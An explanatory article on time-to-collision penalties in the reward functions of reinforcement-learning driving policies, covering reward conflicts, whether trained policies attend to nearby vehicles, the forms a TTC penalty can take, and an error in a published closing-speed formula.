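# Time-to-Collision Terms in the Reward Functions of Driving Agents

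## What is a driving policy rewarded for, and what is time-to-collision?

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current velocity. Road-safety researchers introduced it in the early 1970s to grade near-misses. Engineers now also use it in the reward from which self-driving software learns. This TTC term is usually a penalty that applies while TTC is below some threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. Engineers hope the penalty will teach the car to respond to surrounding traffic well before a crash is imminent.

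A driving policy is a neural network that maps what the car observes to an action. Engineers train one in two main ways. In imitation learning, they fit the network to recordings of human drivers. In reinforcement learning, they let the policy drive, nearly always in a simulator, score what happens, and adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule is called the reward function, and it can include time-to-collision (TTC) terms.

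### Learning to drive from a reward

*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025), for example, describes an open framework for training driving policies. The simulator plays nine-second scenes recorded in real traffic. The first second only supplies history. The policy then controls one vehicle, called the ego vehicle, for the remaining eight seconds and makes ten decisions per second.

At each of these time steps, the policy receives an observation containing the recent positions, velocities and sizes of the eight nearest road users (its neighbours), points along the edges of the road, the state of nearby traffic lights, and ten points marking the route ahead. It responds with an action, made up of an acceleration and a steering command. The simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly and returns a reward, which is a single number. In the version of the reward that scored best overall, colliding,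 leaving the road or running a red light subtracts 1 and ends the episode. Each step in which the car advances along its route adds 0.2, and each step off the route subtracts 0.6.

The policy does not try to maximise the reward of the current step. Its target is the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below one, so later rewards count for less. Charraut and colleagues set it to 0.99. At ten steps per second, a collision three seconds away is 30 steps ahead, so its penalty of 1 is discounted to 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. For a collision eight seconds away, the penalty is discounted to about 0.45.

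The return depends on what happens next, so it is unknown when the policy acts. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes the standard scheme. Suppose the critic estimates the return from the present situation at 8.0. The policy acts, the car receives a reward of 0.2 for progress, and a van pulls out ahead. The critic estimates the return from this new situation at only 7.0, so the revised estimate for the earlier situation is 0.2 + 0.99 × 7.0 = 7.13. Training moves the critic's estimate from 8.0 towards 7.13. It also makes the action less likely in similar situations, because the outcome was 0.87 below the estimate. Over millions of steps, these corrections carry information about a crash back from the impact to the decisions that led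 to it. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm behind the best V-Max policy, is a variant of this scheme that adds a small bonus for varied actions so that the policy keeps exploring.

### The parts of a driving reward, and why they conflict

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms that researchers have used into four main categories:

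- Safety terms penalise collisions, and sometimes near-collisions or short distances to other vehicles.
- Progress terms pay for distance covered, for speed, or for reaching the destination. Some designs charge a small fee for every step that passes instead.
- Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration and braking, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and abrupt steering.
- Traffic-rule terms cover matters such as speed limits, lane discipline and right of way.

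Even this list leaves out much of what people care about in a drive. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds fuel, wear on the vehicle, and effects on pedestrians, other drivers and whoever maintains the road.

The categories conflict. A parked car is about as safe as a car can be, and any movement towards the destination adds risk. Emergency braking may prevent a crash, but a comfort term penalises it. Most designs still add the terms into one number, often with a weight on each, and the weights determine how much of one good the policy will give up for another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on training with ranked objectives, treats this merging as the core problem of classical driving rewards. It notes that having a language model write the reward function does not remove the problem, because the result is still a single sum.

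Charraut and colleagues measured the tension by training the same network under three reward functions. The first penalized only collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The second added the route and progress terms described above. The third added rewards for comfort and speed, and a penalty for speeding. Each figure below is an average over three training runs.

| Reward | Scenarios with a collision | Distance covered, relative to the recorded human driver | Scenarios rated comfortable |
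|---|---|---|---|
| Violations only | 2.2% | 79% | 57% |
| Plus route and progress | 1.8% | 165% | 50% |
| Plus comfort and speed | 2.5% | 200% | 35% |

With penalties alone, the policy drove timidly. With a reward for speed, it covered the most ground but also hit the most things. Oddly, the only reward function that rewarded comfort produced the least comfortable driving. Charraut and colleagues suggest that the comfort signal was hard to learn and that the stronger incentive to drive fast overshadowed it.

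Badly balanced weights can make a reward function score a crash above staying parked. Knox and colleagues tested whether published driving rewards score a parked car above one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, a ranking on which nearly everyone would agree. They could do the calculation for nine of the reward functions they studied in detail, and seven of those scored the crash higher. The V-Max reward with route and progress terms does too. A car that advances for four seconds and then crashes collects 40 × 0.2 − 1 = 7 points before discounting, while a car that never moves collects none. A clean run of eight seconds collects 16, so the reward does favour arriving safely. But the collision penalty only cancels the reward for half a second of progress, so the main deterrent to crashing is the future reward the policy loses when the episode ends.

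### Sparse and dense rewards

Reward terms also differ in how often they give the learner feedback, which matters a good deal for TTC. Dense rewards arrive at most time steps, and sparse rewards arrive only at rare events. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical mixture. Its three dense terms reward distance along the lane, reward speed and penalise drifting from the lane centre. A sparse fourth term, given at the end of the episode, is a bonus for completing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Other vehicles affect this reward only through the crash penalty.

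Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that collision penalties, speed terms and terms for deviation from the lane centre were among the most frequent reward terms. They class the collision penalty as sparse and the other two as dense. They cite two papers for TTC penalties.

A collision penalty becomes sparser as the policy drives better. The V-Max policy trained with route and progress terms collides in about 1.8% of its scenarios, or one in 57. At 80 steps per scenario, the collision penalty applies at roughly one step in 4,500, whereas the progress term gives a reward at nearly every step in which the car is moving. Abouelazm and colleagues also point out that when a penalty applies only on contact, a trajectory that nearly ends in a collision scores the same as one that keeps well clear.

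Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a sparse safety penalty for the collision itself with a dense one that grows with the risk of the present situation. Distance to the nearest vehicle is a simple candidate for the dense term, but unlike TTC, it ignores motion. A gap of five metres is normal in a queue at a traffic light but alarming on a motorway.

### Time-to-collision

For one vehicle approaching another in the same lane, TTC is the gap between them divided by the closing speed, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks:

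TTC = gap / closing speed

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 m behind a van doing 10 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s, so TTC is 30 / 10 = 3 seconds. If the ego vehicle slowed at once to 15 m/s, the closing speed would halve and TTC would double to 6 seconds. If it slowed to 10 m/s, the gap would stop shrinking and TTC would have no finite value, however small the gap.

The TTC calculation assumes that neither party brakes, accelerates or turns. Drivers usually do react, so most encounters with a TTC of three seconds end without incident. When several vehicles are nearby, a simulator can compute a TTC for each and keep the smallest. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, do this at every time step, measuring the time until the outlines of the two vehicles would first overlap.

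Time-to-collision (TTC) comes from Hayward's *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (1972), which proposed it as the unit of a scale for detecting traffic near-misses objectively. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, describes how he applied it. During an encounter, TTC falls, reaches a minimum, and rises again once somebody brakes or swerves. The minimum indicates how close the encounter came to a crash.

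Researchers wanted such a scale because crashes are too rare to measure safety conveniently. Davis and colleagues note that even at a busy urban intersection, it may take several years of observation to estimate the crash rate acceptably well. Near-misses, which the field calls "traffic conflicts", are far more frequent. Perkins and Harris are usually credited with first using them in place of crashes, in 1968. During the 1970s, several groups in North America and Europe developed their own versions of the method. An early Swedish version counted a conflict as serious if TTC was below 1.5 seconds when a road user began evasive action. At urban intersections, this gave an estimated crash rate on the order of one per 100,000 serious conflicts.

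Conflicts are a useful but imperfect substitute for crashes. Some studies found that places with more conflicts also had more crashes, while others found no relation or the reverse. One difficulty is that situations with the same TTC can differ in danger. A car closing at 10 m/s on an obstacle 30 m away has a TTC of 3 seconds and can stop in time by braking gently, at about 1.7 m/s². A car closing at 30 m/s on an obstacle 90 m away has the same TTC but must brake hard, at 5 m/s². The Swedish researchers encountered this problem when they extended their method to rural roads, and they eventually graded conflicts by both TTC and closing speed.

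The argument for using TTC in a reward function is similar to the one in road safety. Crashes give too little information, and TTC can be measured in the many moments when nothing has gone wrong yet. But Hayward's scale was used to measure drivers who were not trying to score well on it, whereas a reward function uses TTC to train a policy, which adjusts its driving to score better.

### Attention weights

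Some of the evidence on TTC terms concerns the network's attention layer, which combines a list of items, called tokens, in proportions that depend on the situation. In the policies that Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied, the list has 280 tokens: 40 for the neighbours (eight neighbours at five moments each), 200 for points of the road, 25 for traffic lights, 10 for the route and 5 for the ego vehicle. The layer compares each token with a set of learned queries, which are vectors that act roughly as search terms, and scores how well it matches. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, called attention weights. The layer then passes on a weighted average of the tokens' contents, to which a token with a weight near zero adds almost nothing. If every token had the same weight, the neighbours together would receive 40/280, or about 14%. Because the total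 is fixed, more attention to neighbours means less to something else. Whether a large weight shows that the network relies on a token is disputed.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three policies with the same architecture and training data but different rewards, only one of which included a TTC term. On average, policies trained under the three rewards completed between 96.7% and 97.4% of their test scenarios without a collision, a road departure or a red-light violation. We can infer little from such close scores about whether the networks handle nearby road users in the same way, and a difference inside the network may not affect how the car drives. Evaluating a TTC term therefore means asking both whether it changes what the policy takes into account and whether it makes the car drive better.

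## Why would a trained driving policy neglect the vehicles around it?

Suppose a van approaches from a side street and the ego vehicle drives on without reacting. This could happen for three reasons, and changing the reward helps with only some of them.

- The van is missing from the input. It is out of range, or the software that prepares the observation has dropped it. No reward term can make the policy respond to this particular van. At most, a penalty could make the car more cautious wherever unseen vans are common.
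- The van is in the input but barely affects the output. The network receives its position and speed, yet would steer and accelerate in nearly the same way without them. A reward term might cure this if the cause is that training gave the network too little reason to use the information.
- The van affects the output, but the policy accepts the risk. The critic's estimate drops when the van appears, and driving on still has the highest expected return. A reward term can cure this directly, because a higher price on close approaches changes which action is best.

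All three look the same from outside the car. To tell them apart, we have to check what the network receives, what happens to its output when we remove the van, and which behavior earns reward.

### Near-misses in V-Max

The V-Max training framework shows how common close approaches are in a policy that scores well. Charraut and colleagues built it on Waymax, a driving simulator that runs fast enough on graphics processors for reinforcement learning. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of real traffic recorded in American cities. The simulator supplies exact positions and speeds, so the close approaches can't result from errors in reading camera images.

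The other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the ego vehicle, so the car behind may run into it if the policy drives more slowly than the human did. The benchmark therefore also counts at-fault collisions, which exclude cases such as another car hitting the ego vehicle from behind.

The table compares the recorded human driver with the best of three training runs for each learned policy and with two planners that follow hand-written rules. The TTC column gives the share of scenarios in which TTC to the vehicles ahead stayed above 0.95 seconds.

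| Driver | Any collision | At-fault collision | TTC stayed above 0.95 s | Progress relative to the human recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 0.6% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning (Soft Actor-Critic) | 1.7% | 1.2% | 92.5% | 169% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 7.8% | 5.6% | 83.6% | 190% |
| Imitation | 13.1% | 4.5% | 94.8% | 87% |
| Imitation plus Soft Actor-Critic | 2.2% | 1.5% | 95.2% | 160% |
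| Car-following rule (IDM) | 7.5% | 3.3% | 92.0% | 151% |
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 4.7% | 1.1% | 94.6% | 158% |

Charraut and colleagues put most of their tuning effort into Soft Actor-Critic. They think this explains the poor results of imitation and of PPO, another widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

The Soft Actor-Critic policy broke the TTC limit in 7.5% of scenarios, compared with 0.8% for the human. These near-misses were about four times as common as the policy's collisions. The V-Max reward with route and progress terms does not directly penalize near-misses.

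The TTC figure combines how fast a car drives, how closely it follows and how well it responds, so it does not show that the network ignores the vehicles around it. The car-following rule calculates its speed from the gap and closing speed to the vehicle ahead, so it cannot ignore that vehicle, yet it did slightly worse on TTC than the Soft Actor-Critic policy. The imitation policy did better on TTC but collided more than seven times as often. About two-thirds of its collisions were not its fault, as we would expect of a slow car in traffic that cannot react.

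### Neighbours missing from the input

V-Max gives the policy only the eight road users closest to the ego vehicle, regardless of the danger they pose, although a simulated scene can hold up to 64 objects. Eight parked cars within 15 m would exclude a car 40 m away that is closing at 20 m/s, with a TTC of 2 seconds. If the reward penalised low TTC to that car, the policy could not observe the cause of the penalty.

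A change to the input can remove such a blind spot. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator, using a picture of the scene from above as input. In the older design it built on, the picture extended 30 m ahead, 8 m behind and 19 m to each side. Traffic in the benchmark drives at up to 80 km/h, and at that speed a car coming from the side covers 19 m in less than 0.9 seconds. *CaRL* extended the view to 78 m ahead, 50 m behind and 64 m to each side, which gives nearly three seconds of warning.

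Their figure for vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but they give no unit for it. The policy with the wider view also completed less of its routes, 63% on average, down from 94%. If the figure counts collisions per kilometre, as is usual for CARLA benchmarks, the improvement is real. If it counts collisions per route, the policy had about a third fewer collisions over about a third less driving, so its collision rate per kilometre barely changed.

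The driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for each infraction, fell from 41 to 31. The wider picture was also coarser, at 2 pixels per metre instead of 5. It showed the planned route only inside intersections, so the policy sometimes took the wrong turn. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the wider view.

The policy with the wide view did better when trained on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, with larger batches. It reached a driving score of 64 and completed 82% of its routes, and its collision figure fell to 0.36. Jaeger and colleagues report that the wide view was important for getting scores above 50. Their reward already included a TTC penalty before they widened the view, but the policy could not learn from it to respond to cars outside the picture.

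### Neighbours that the network receives but may not use

The usual argument for a dense TTC term starts from the rarity of collision penalties. In V-Max, the penalty applies at about one step in 4,500. Soft Actor-Critic there learns from random batches of 64 stored steps, so at that rate about one batch in 70 contains a collision.

This could affect what the encoder learns. The encoder is the part of the network that turns raw observations into internal features, and training adjusts it only to improve the critic's estimates or the policy's actions. The route and the road edges help predict reward at almost every step, while neighbouring vehicles help mainly at the rare steps that lead to a crash. The encoder might therefore develop detailed features for the road and crude ones for the traffic.

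This explanation is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt its strong form. An untrained policy crashes often, so the collision penalty becomes rare only once the policy drives fairly well. The critic also spreads information about a crash over the steps before it, so the network still learns something about neighbouring vehicles from many steps without a collision.

V-Max's comparison of encoders is harder to reconcile with the idea that a policy trained with a sparse collision penalty neglects its neighbours. Charraut and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed only the network. The policy collided in 25.1% of scenarios without separate encoding of the different inputs, in 9.2% with a small separate network for each type of input, and in 1.8% with the best attention-based encoder. A sparse penalty was evidently enough to teach a suitable network to avoid most crashes, which it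 could hardly do without using its neighbours' positions. It remains plausible that the policy responds when a crash is close but makes little use of neighbours while the risk is low.

A network may also leave information unused because another input makes the same reward easier to earn. Jaeger and colleagues gave their policy a picture of the scene that included a route mask, a band marking the exact lanes that a route-planning algorithm had chosen. The policy nearly always stayed on the band, even when the reward allowed it to use other lanes. They concluded that it had probably learned to ignore the road and the lane markings and to steer by the mask. It changed lanes wherever the mask did, which led to crashes on highways.

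Jaeger and colleagues then drew the mask only inside intersections. The policy began to choose its own lanes and had fewer of these lane-change collisions, but it took some wrong turns. They inferred the neglect from how the car drove and did not test the network directly. Still, removing information changed the behaviour when loosening the reward had not been enough.

Jaeger and colleagues raise a related objection to V-Max: it gives the policy a fine-grained version of the path that the human drove, which they say makes steering trivial. Charraut and colleagues built their paths from lane data to avoid revealing, for instance, where the human stopped for other cars, but they still give the policy the path that contains the human's actual route. If Jaeger and colleagues are right, V-Max policies need information about nearby vehicles mainly to decide how fast to go.

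### Tests that remove or move neighbours

The direct test of whether a planner uses information about a neighbouring vehicle is to delete or move that vehicle in the input, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. Most recent tests of this kind examined planners trained by imitation, so they give only indirect evidence about reward functions.

The clearest failures come from Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*. Their planner receives a list of objects, which makes the input easy to edit, and learned by imitating a rule-based expert in CARLA. It scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short test routes, which was a record for learned planners. They then altered individual scenes:

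- With construction works blocking its lane and traffic oncoming, the planner correctly waited. When they rotated the ego vehicle by about 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had already begun to pull out, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, despite the oncoming cars. This happened in all four scenarios that they tried.
- When a parked car cut in ahead, the planner slowed down more the closer it was, as it should. At less than 6 m it planned to drive on at 36 km/h, into the other car.
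- It steered around construction works even when they had moved them to the opposite lane. When they removed the cones and left the large warning sign standing, it did not react to the sign.

Gerstenecker and colleagues trace the first failure to the training data. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, and the data contain only successful drives. In these data, the car's own angle therefore predicts a clear road, so the planner can manage without checking for traffic. This result may not apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which would probably pull out into traffic at some point during training and be penalized for the crash.

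Other planners did better on similar tests. One is SparseDrive, which plans from camera images and learned by imitation. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted objects one at a time from the input to SparseDrive's planning stage, in 81 frames of real traffic. They judged each object's relevance by a formula that combines TTC, overlap with the ego vehicle's path and object type. Deleting a relevant object shifted the plan by 4.6% on average, and deleting an irrelevant one shifted it by 0.5%.

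The planner thus responded mostly to relevant objects, though in a typical frame the most influential irrelevant object shifted the plan by 4.8%, as much as an average relevant one. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because it sets the largest of dozens of values against a mean.

*Auto-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar result for a planner trained to predict a compressed form of its own future path. Masking all moving road users changed this prediction about three times as much as masking random areas of the same size. Masking the road users had the larger effect in 71% of about 15,000 samples.

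If removing the surrounding vehicles barely changes a planner's score, that is much weaker evidence of neglect than if it barely changes the planner's output. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) examined networks that predict where road users will go next. A few neighbours made the predictions more accurate and many made them less accurate. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the networks did only marginally better than when they ignored all neighbours. Neighbours therefore had little effect on overall accuracy, although individual ones can change a prediction a great deal.

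Conversely, a planner can score well with poor information about traffic. Many benchmarks are open-loop, meaning they compare the plan with the human's recorded path and never carry it out. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the camera input left such scores almost unchanged, because the car's own speed and heading already predict most of the path. *MAP* (2025) describes a simplified planner that matched recorded paths well but had a relatively poor collision rate. The paper attributes this to leaving out components that would have helped the planner perceive other road users.

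Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the V-Max setting in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies on Waymo scenes, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning, and removed neighbours at random from 10,000 scenes. With every neighbour gone, both kinds of policy left the road more often and made less progress towards the goal, even though an empty road should be easier. So neighbours did affect the output, but partly in a way unrelated to avoiding them. The problem shrank with more training data.

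Jeon and colleagues also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a neighbouring vehicle's future position from the network's internal features. With more training data, the features represented vehicles that would soon be near the ego vehicle better than distant ones. Among the nearby vehicles, however, the features did not clearly separate those approaching from those moving away, the distinction that TTC captures.

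In episodes that ended in a crash, information about the region near the ego vehicle became prominent only in the last ten steps, or one second. The pattern was similar for reinforcement learning, though based on far fewer crashes. Jeon and colleagues interpret this as a failure to anticipate. I would give it less weight, because looking only at crashes selects for cases in which the policy responded too late. The same analysis of near-misses would be more informative.

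Finally, they edited the internal features of a single neighbour, usually to place it on the ego vehicle's path, and checked whether the planned path changed. It did in 37 of 58 cases for the policy trained by reinforcement learning, and in 36 of 59 for the one trained by imitation. They read the plan with another probe and did not let the car drive on, so these figures describe the network's internal plan, not its driving. Even so, a policy that ignored its neighbours altogether would be unlikely to produce these results. Both policies appear to use information about their neighbours, but only partly and sometimes wrongly.

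### Neighbours that the policy responds to, while accepting the risk

A policy may use all the information about a neighbour and still drive close to it because the reward makes that worthwhile. The V-Max reward with route and progress terms shows how. It pays 0.2 for every step with any forward movement, so slowing down is free but stopping is not. Suppose four seconds remain and the car can either stop for one second, which is safe, or drive on with some probability p of a crash. Leaving discounting aside:

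- Stopping forgoes 10 of the remaining 40 payments and earns 30 × 0.2 = 6.
- Driving on earns 40 × 0.2 = 8 without a crash and −1 with one, or 8 − 9p on average.

Driving on is the better choice whenever p is below 2/9, or about 22%. Even a policy that estimated the danger perfectly would accept a one-in-five chance of a crash to avoid a one-second stop.

Jaeger and colleagues saw this problem when they moved their method to nuPlan, a simulator with 15-second scenes. A car could finish its route before the scene ended, and after that it had no more reward to lose by crashing. The policies drove aggressively and put less weight on avoiding collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a small reward for every step the car survived, so that crashing always meant losing reward.

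## How is a time-to-collision term written, and what does each form reward?

How strongly a TTC term discourages close approaches depends on how the penalty grows as TTC falls, how large it is relative to the other rewards, and which road users it covers.

### From TTC to a penalty

The simplest form is a fixed penalty p at every time step in which TTC is below a threshold τ:

reward = −p if TTC < τ, otherwise 0

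*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this form to train a policy in the CARLA simulator. Each step with a TTC below the threshold to a vehicle ahead subtracts 200 points, the same as a crash. The car earns one point per step for each metre per second of speed, up to a desired speed of 8 m/s. One step below the threshold therefore cancels 25 steps of driving at 8 m/s, and two such steps lose more points than a crash.

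A fixed penalty depends only on whether TTC is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 seconds, a car with a TTC of 0.5 seconds receives the same penalty as one with a TTC of 1.4 seconds. Braking avoids the penalty only once it raises TTC above the threshold, and raising TTC further brings no extra reward. The policy can therefore reduce its total penalty by spending fewer steps below the threshold.

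A linear ramp gives partial credit:

reward = −w × max(0, 1 − TTC/τ)

The penalty is zero at the threshold and rises to its maximum, w, at contact. Below the threshold, any braking that raises TTC immediately lowers the penalty. Benabdelouahad and colleagues used this form in their study of attention, with w = 0.2 and τ = 1.5 seconds.

The inverse of TTC gives a steeper curve:

reward = −c / TTC

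Since TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, a penalty of −c / TTC equals −c × closing speed / gap. At a given gap, halving the closing speed halves the penalty, and a car that matches the speed of the vehicle ahead receives no penalty. Designers have to cap the penalty because it grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. They also have to set it to zero when the gap is growing, because the closing speed is then negative and the penalty would become a bonus for falling back.

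Abouelazm and colleagues describe the inverse of time-to-collision as more realistic than a constant and apply it only below a threshold. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) prints the inverse without a threshold in its reward for motorway driving, so every vehicle that the car is gaining on adds a penalty, however far away it is. The paper sums separate penalties for the vehicle ahead, the vehicle ahead in the lane the car is moving into, and vehicles alongside. A scaling function keeps the whole reward between −1 and 1.

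A logarithmic penalty, −c × ln(τ/TTC) below the threshold, also grows without limit, but more slowly. Each halving of TTC adds about 0.69c to it, whereas an inverse penalty doubles.

The inverse form trains a vehicle to provoke crashes when its sign is reversed. Cho and Behl (2020) used it this way in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* to look for situations that Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, handles badly. Their learner controlled another vehicle in the simulation and, in one version, the weather. Its reward was 1/TTC at each step and 100 for a collision.

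TTC can also enter the reward as a factor:

reward = progress × f(TTC)

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, multiply progress along the route by six such factors, which cover TTC, comfort, speed and position on the road. The TTC factor stays between 0.1 and 1 and varies when TTC is between 0.5 and 3 seconds. A close approach can take away up to 90% of the progress reward but can't make it negative. The loss is proportional to progress, so a fast car can lose more than a slow one, and a stationary car loses nothing when another vehicle drives up to it. Selim and colleagues also subtract a penalty when TTC is below 0.95 seconds, the limit used in the V-Max driving score.

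### A threshold that varies during training

All these forms require a choice of threshold or scale. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, left this choice until after training. They wanted simulated traffic with a range of driving styles, to test whether planners cope with drivers unlike those they trained with. They trained a single policy to control every vehicle in a scene. At the start of each episode, they drew a TTC threshold for each vehicle, uniformly between 0 and 10 seconds, and the vehicle received a penalty of 0.1 for each step its TTC was below that threshold. The policy took the threshold as an input, along with nine other reward settings that also varied.

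The policy must observe the threshold to learn a different response to each value. If the threshold were hidden, the policy could respond only to the average penalty. At a TTC below 10 seconds, the threshold is higher than the TTC with probability 1 − TTC/10, so the average penalty is 0.1 × (1 − TTC/10). This penalty rises linearly as TTC falls from 10 seconds, and training with it would produce one compromise style.

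After training, Distelzweig and colleagues set the TTC threshold to 1 second for aggressive drivers, 3 seconds for normal ones and 8 seconds for cautious ones. These profiles also differ in other settings, such as the speed limit, so the threshold explains only part of the difference between them.

The table shows what several forms add to the reward at one time step. The inverse and logarithmic rows use a weight of 0.1 for illustration. The last row applies the factor to a progress reward of 0.2 and omits the separate penalty below 0.95 seconds. The factor is assumed to rise linearly from 0.1 to 1.

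| Form | TTC 3 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, threshold 1 s (Distelzweig and colleagues, aggressive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Fixed, threshold 3 s (normal) | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fixed, threshold 8 s (cautious) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Linear ramp from 1.5 s (Benabdelouahad and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| Inverse, −0.1/TTC | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
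| Logarithm, −0.1 × ln(3/TTC) | 0 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Factor on progress (Selim and colleagues) | 0 | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.18 |

The weight of a penalty depends on the rest of the reward, even when the figures are similar. Distelzweig and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and very little for speed. At ten steps per second, spending one second below the threshold cancels the reward for the whole trip. In the attention study, the car earns 0.2 for every step in which it advances, so a penalty of 0.1 would cancel only half a step of progress.

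The threshold also determines how hard a car must brake if it starts braking only when the penalty begins. At closing speed w, the gap at that moment is w × τ. Removing the closing speed within that gap takes a deceleration of w²/(2wτ), or w/(2τ). With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a car closing at 10 m/s must brake at 3.3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. At 30 m/s it would need 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage on a dry road. Even with a short threshold, a policy that maximises the return can learn to brake before the penalty starts, because the critic's estimate includes future penalties, but it has to learn this from a signal that arrives late.

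### The three rewards in the attention study

Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared policies trained with three nested rewards:

- The basic reward subtracts 1 for a collision, 1 for leaving the road and 1 for running a red light.
- The minimal reward adds 0.2 for each step in which the car advances along its route and subtracts 0.2 for each step off the route.
- The complete reward also adds 0.2 for each comfortable step, subtracts 0.1 for each step above the speed limit, and subtracts 0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5).

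The TTC penalty reaches its maximum of 0.2 only at the moment of contact, where it exactly cancels the progress reward. At any higher TTC, the car still gains by advancing. If it also drives comfortably and within the speed limit, it earns at least 0.2 per step no matter how close it gets to another vehicle.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at constant speed into a stopped car. TTC falls from 1.4 to 0.1 seconds over 14 steps, and the TTC penalties add up to 1.4, more than the collision penalty of 1. Over the same steps, the ego vehicle receives 2.8 for progress and, if its motion counts as comfortable, another 2.8 for comfort. So the main deterrent to crashing is still the loss of future reward.

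The term has more influence on the choice between driving fast and driving slowly. A car that slows behind another vehicle avoids the TTC penalty and keeps its progress reward of 0.2, which it would lose by stopping. Braking hard enough to count as uncomfortable reduces the reward by another 0.2. At each step, the complete reward therefore favours slowing down early and gently, and gives no immediate gain for an emergency stop.

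Two features of these rewards complicate comparisons between the policies. The complete reward adds three terms at once, so a difference from the minimal policy could come from the comfort or speed term. The off-route penalty may also differ. Benabdelouahad and colleagues give it as 0.2, while Charraut and colleagues give 0.6 in the V-Max paper for what should be the same reward. Charraut's team supplied the trained basic and minimal policies, and Benabdelouahad's team trained the complete one. If both papers give the values used in training, the minimal policy's penalty for leaving the route was three times the complete policy's. That could affect how closely each network follows the route information, which the study measures.

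The complete reward is also different from the third reward in the V-Max paper. Charraut and colleagues write that their third reward encourages the car to keep a safe distance from other vehicles. The formula they print adds only these terms to the route and progress reward:

0.5 if comfortable + 0.3 × max(speed / speed limit, 1) − 0.6 if speeding

None of these terms depends on another vehicle. The speed term also looks like a misprint. As printed, it uses a maximum, so it gives a parked car 0.3 and increases only when the car exceeds the speed limit. A minimum would reward driving up to the limit. The reward used in training may therefore differ from the printed one, which could be checked in the public V-Max code. Unless that code contains a TTC term, the higher collision rate under this reward is not evidence about TTC penalties.

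### Calculating TTC when vehicles are not in the same lane

In a single lane, the closing speed is the difference between two speeds. Elsewhere, direction and position matter too. Benabdelouahad and colleagues define TTC correctly, by when the vehicles' outlines would first overlap, but the formula they print divides the gap by this closing speed:

closing speed = (ego speed − other speed) × cos(difference in heading)

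This formula ignores the other vehicle's position and subtracts the speeds before accounting for their directions. The table compares it with the true rate at which the distance shrinks. When the printed value is zero or negative, the formula replaces it with a tiny positive number, so TTC becomes very large and the penalty disappears.

| Situation | True closing speed | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
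| Ego at 20 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Cars crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s and 20 m from the crossing point | 14.1 m/s | 0 |
| Head-on, both at 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Head-on, ego at 15 m/s, other at 10 m/s | 25 m/s | −5 m/s |
| Ego at 10 m/s, car behind it at 20 m/s | 10 m/s | −10 m/s |
| Ego at 20 m/s, car it has just overtaken at 10 m/s | −10 m/s | 10 m/s |

The formula is right for ordinary following but wrong in the other five cases. It misses the crossing car and both oncoming cars, and it raises a false alarm for a car the ego vehicle is leaving behind.

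The correct calculation uses vectors. Let **r** be the other vehicle's position minus the ego vehicle's, and **v** its velocity minus the ego vehicle's. Then:

closing speed = −(**r** · **v**) / |**r**|

For the crossing cars, **r** = (20, −20) and **v** = (−10, 10). The dot product is −400 and the distance is 28.3 m, so the closing speed is 14.1 m/s. Dividing the distance by this speed gives 2 seconds, which is when both cars reach the crossing point. Their outlines would touch slightly earlier.

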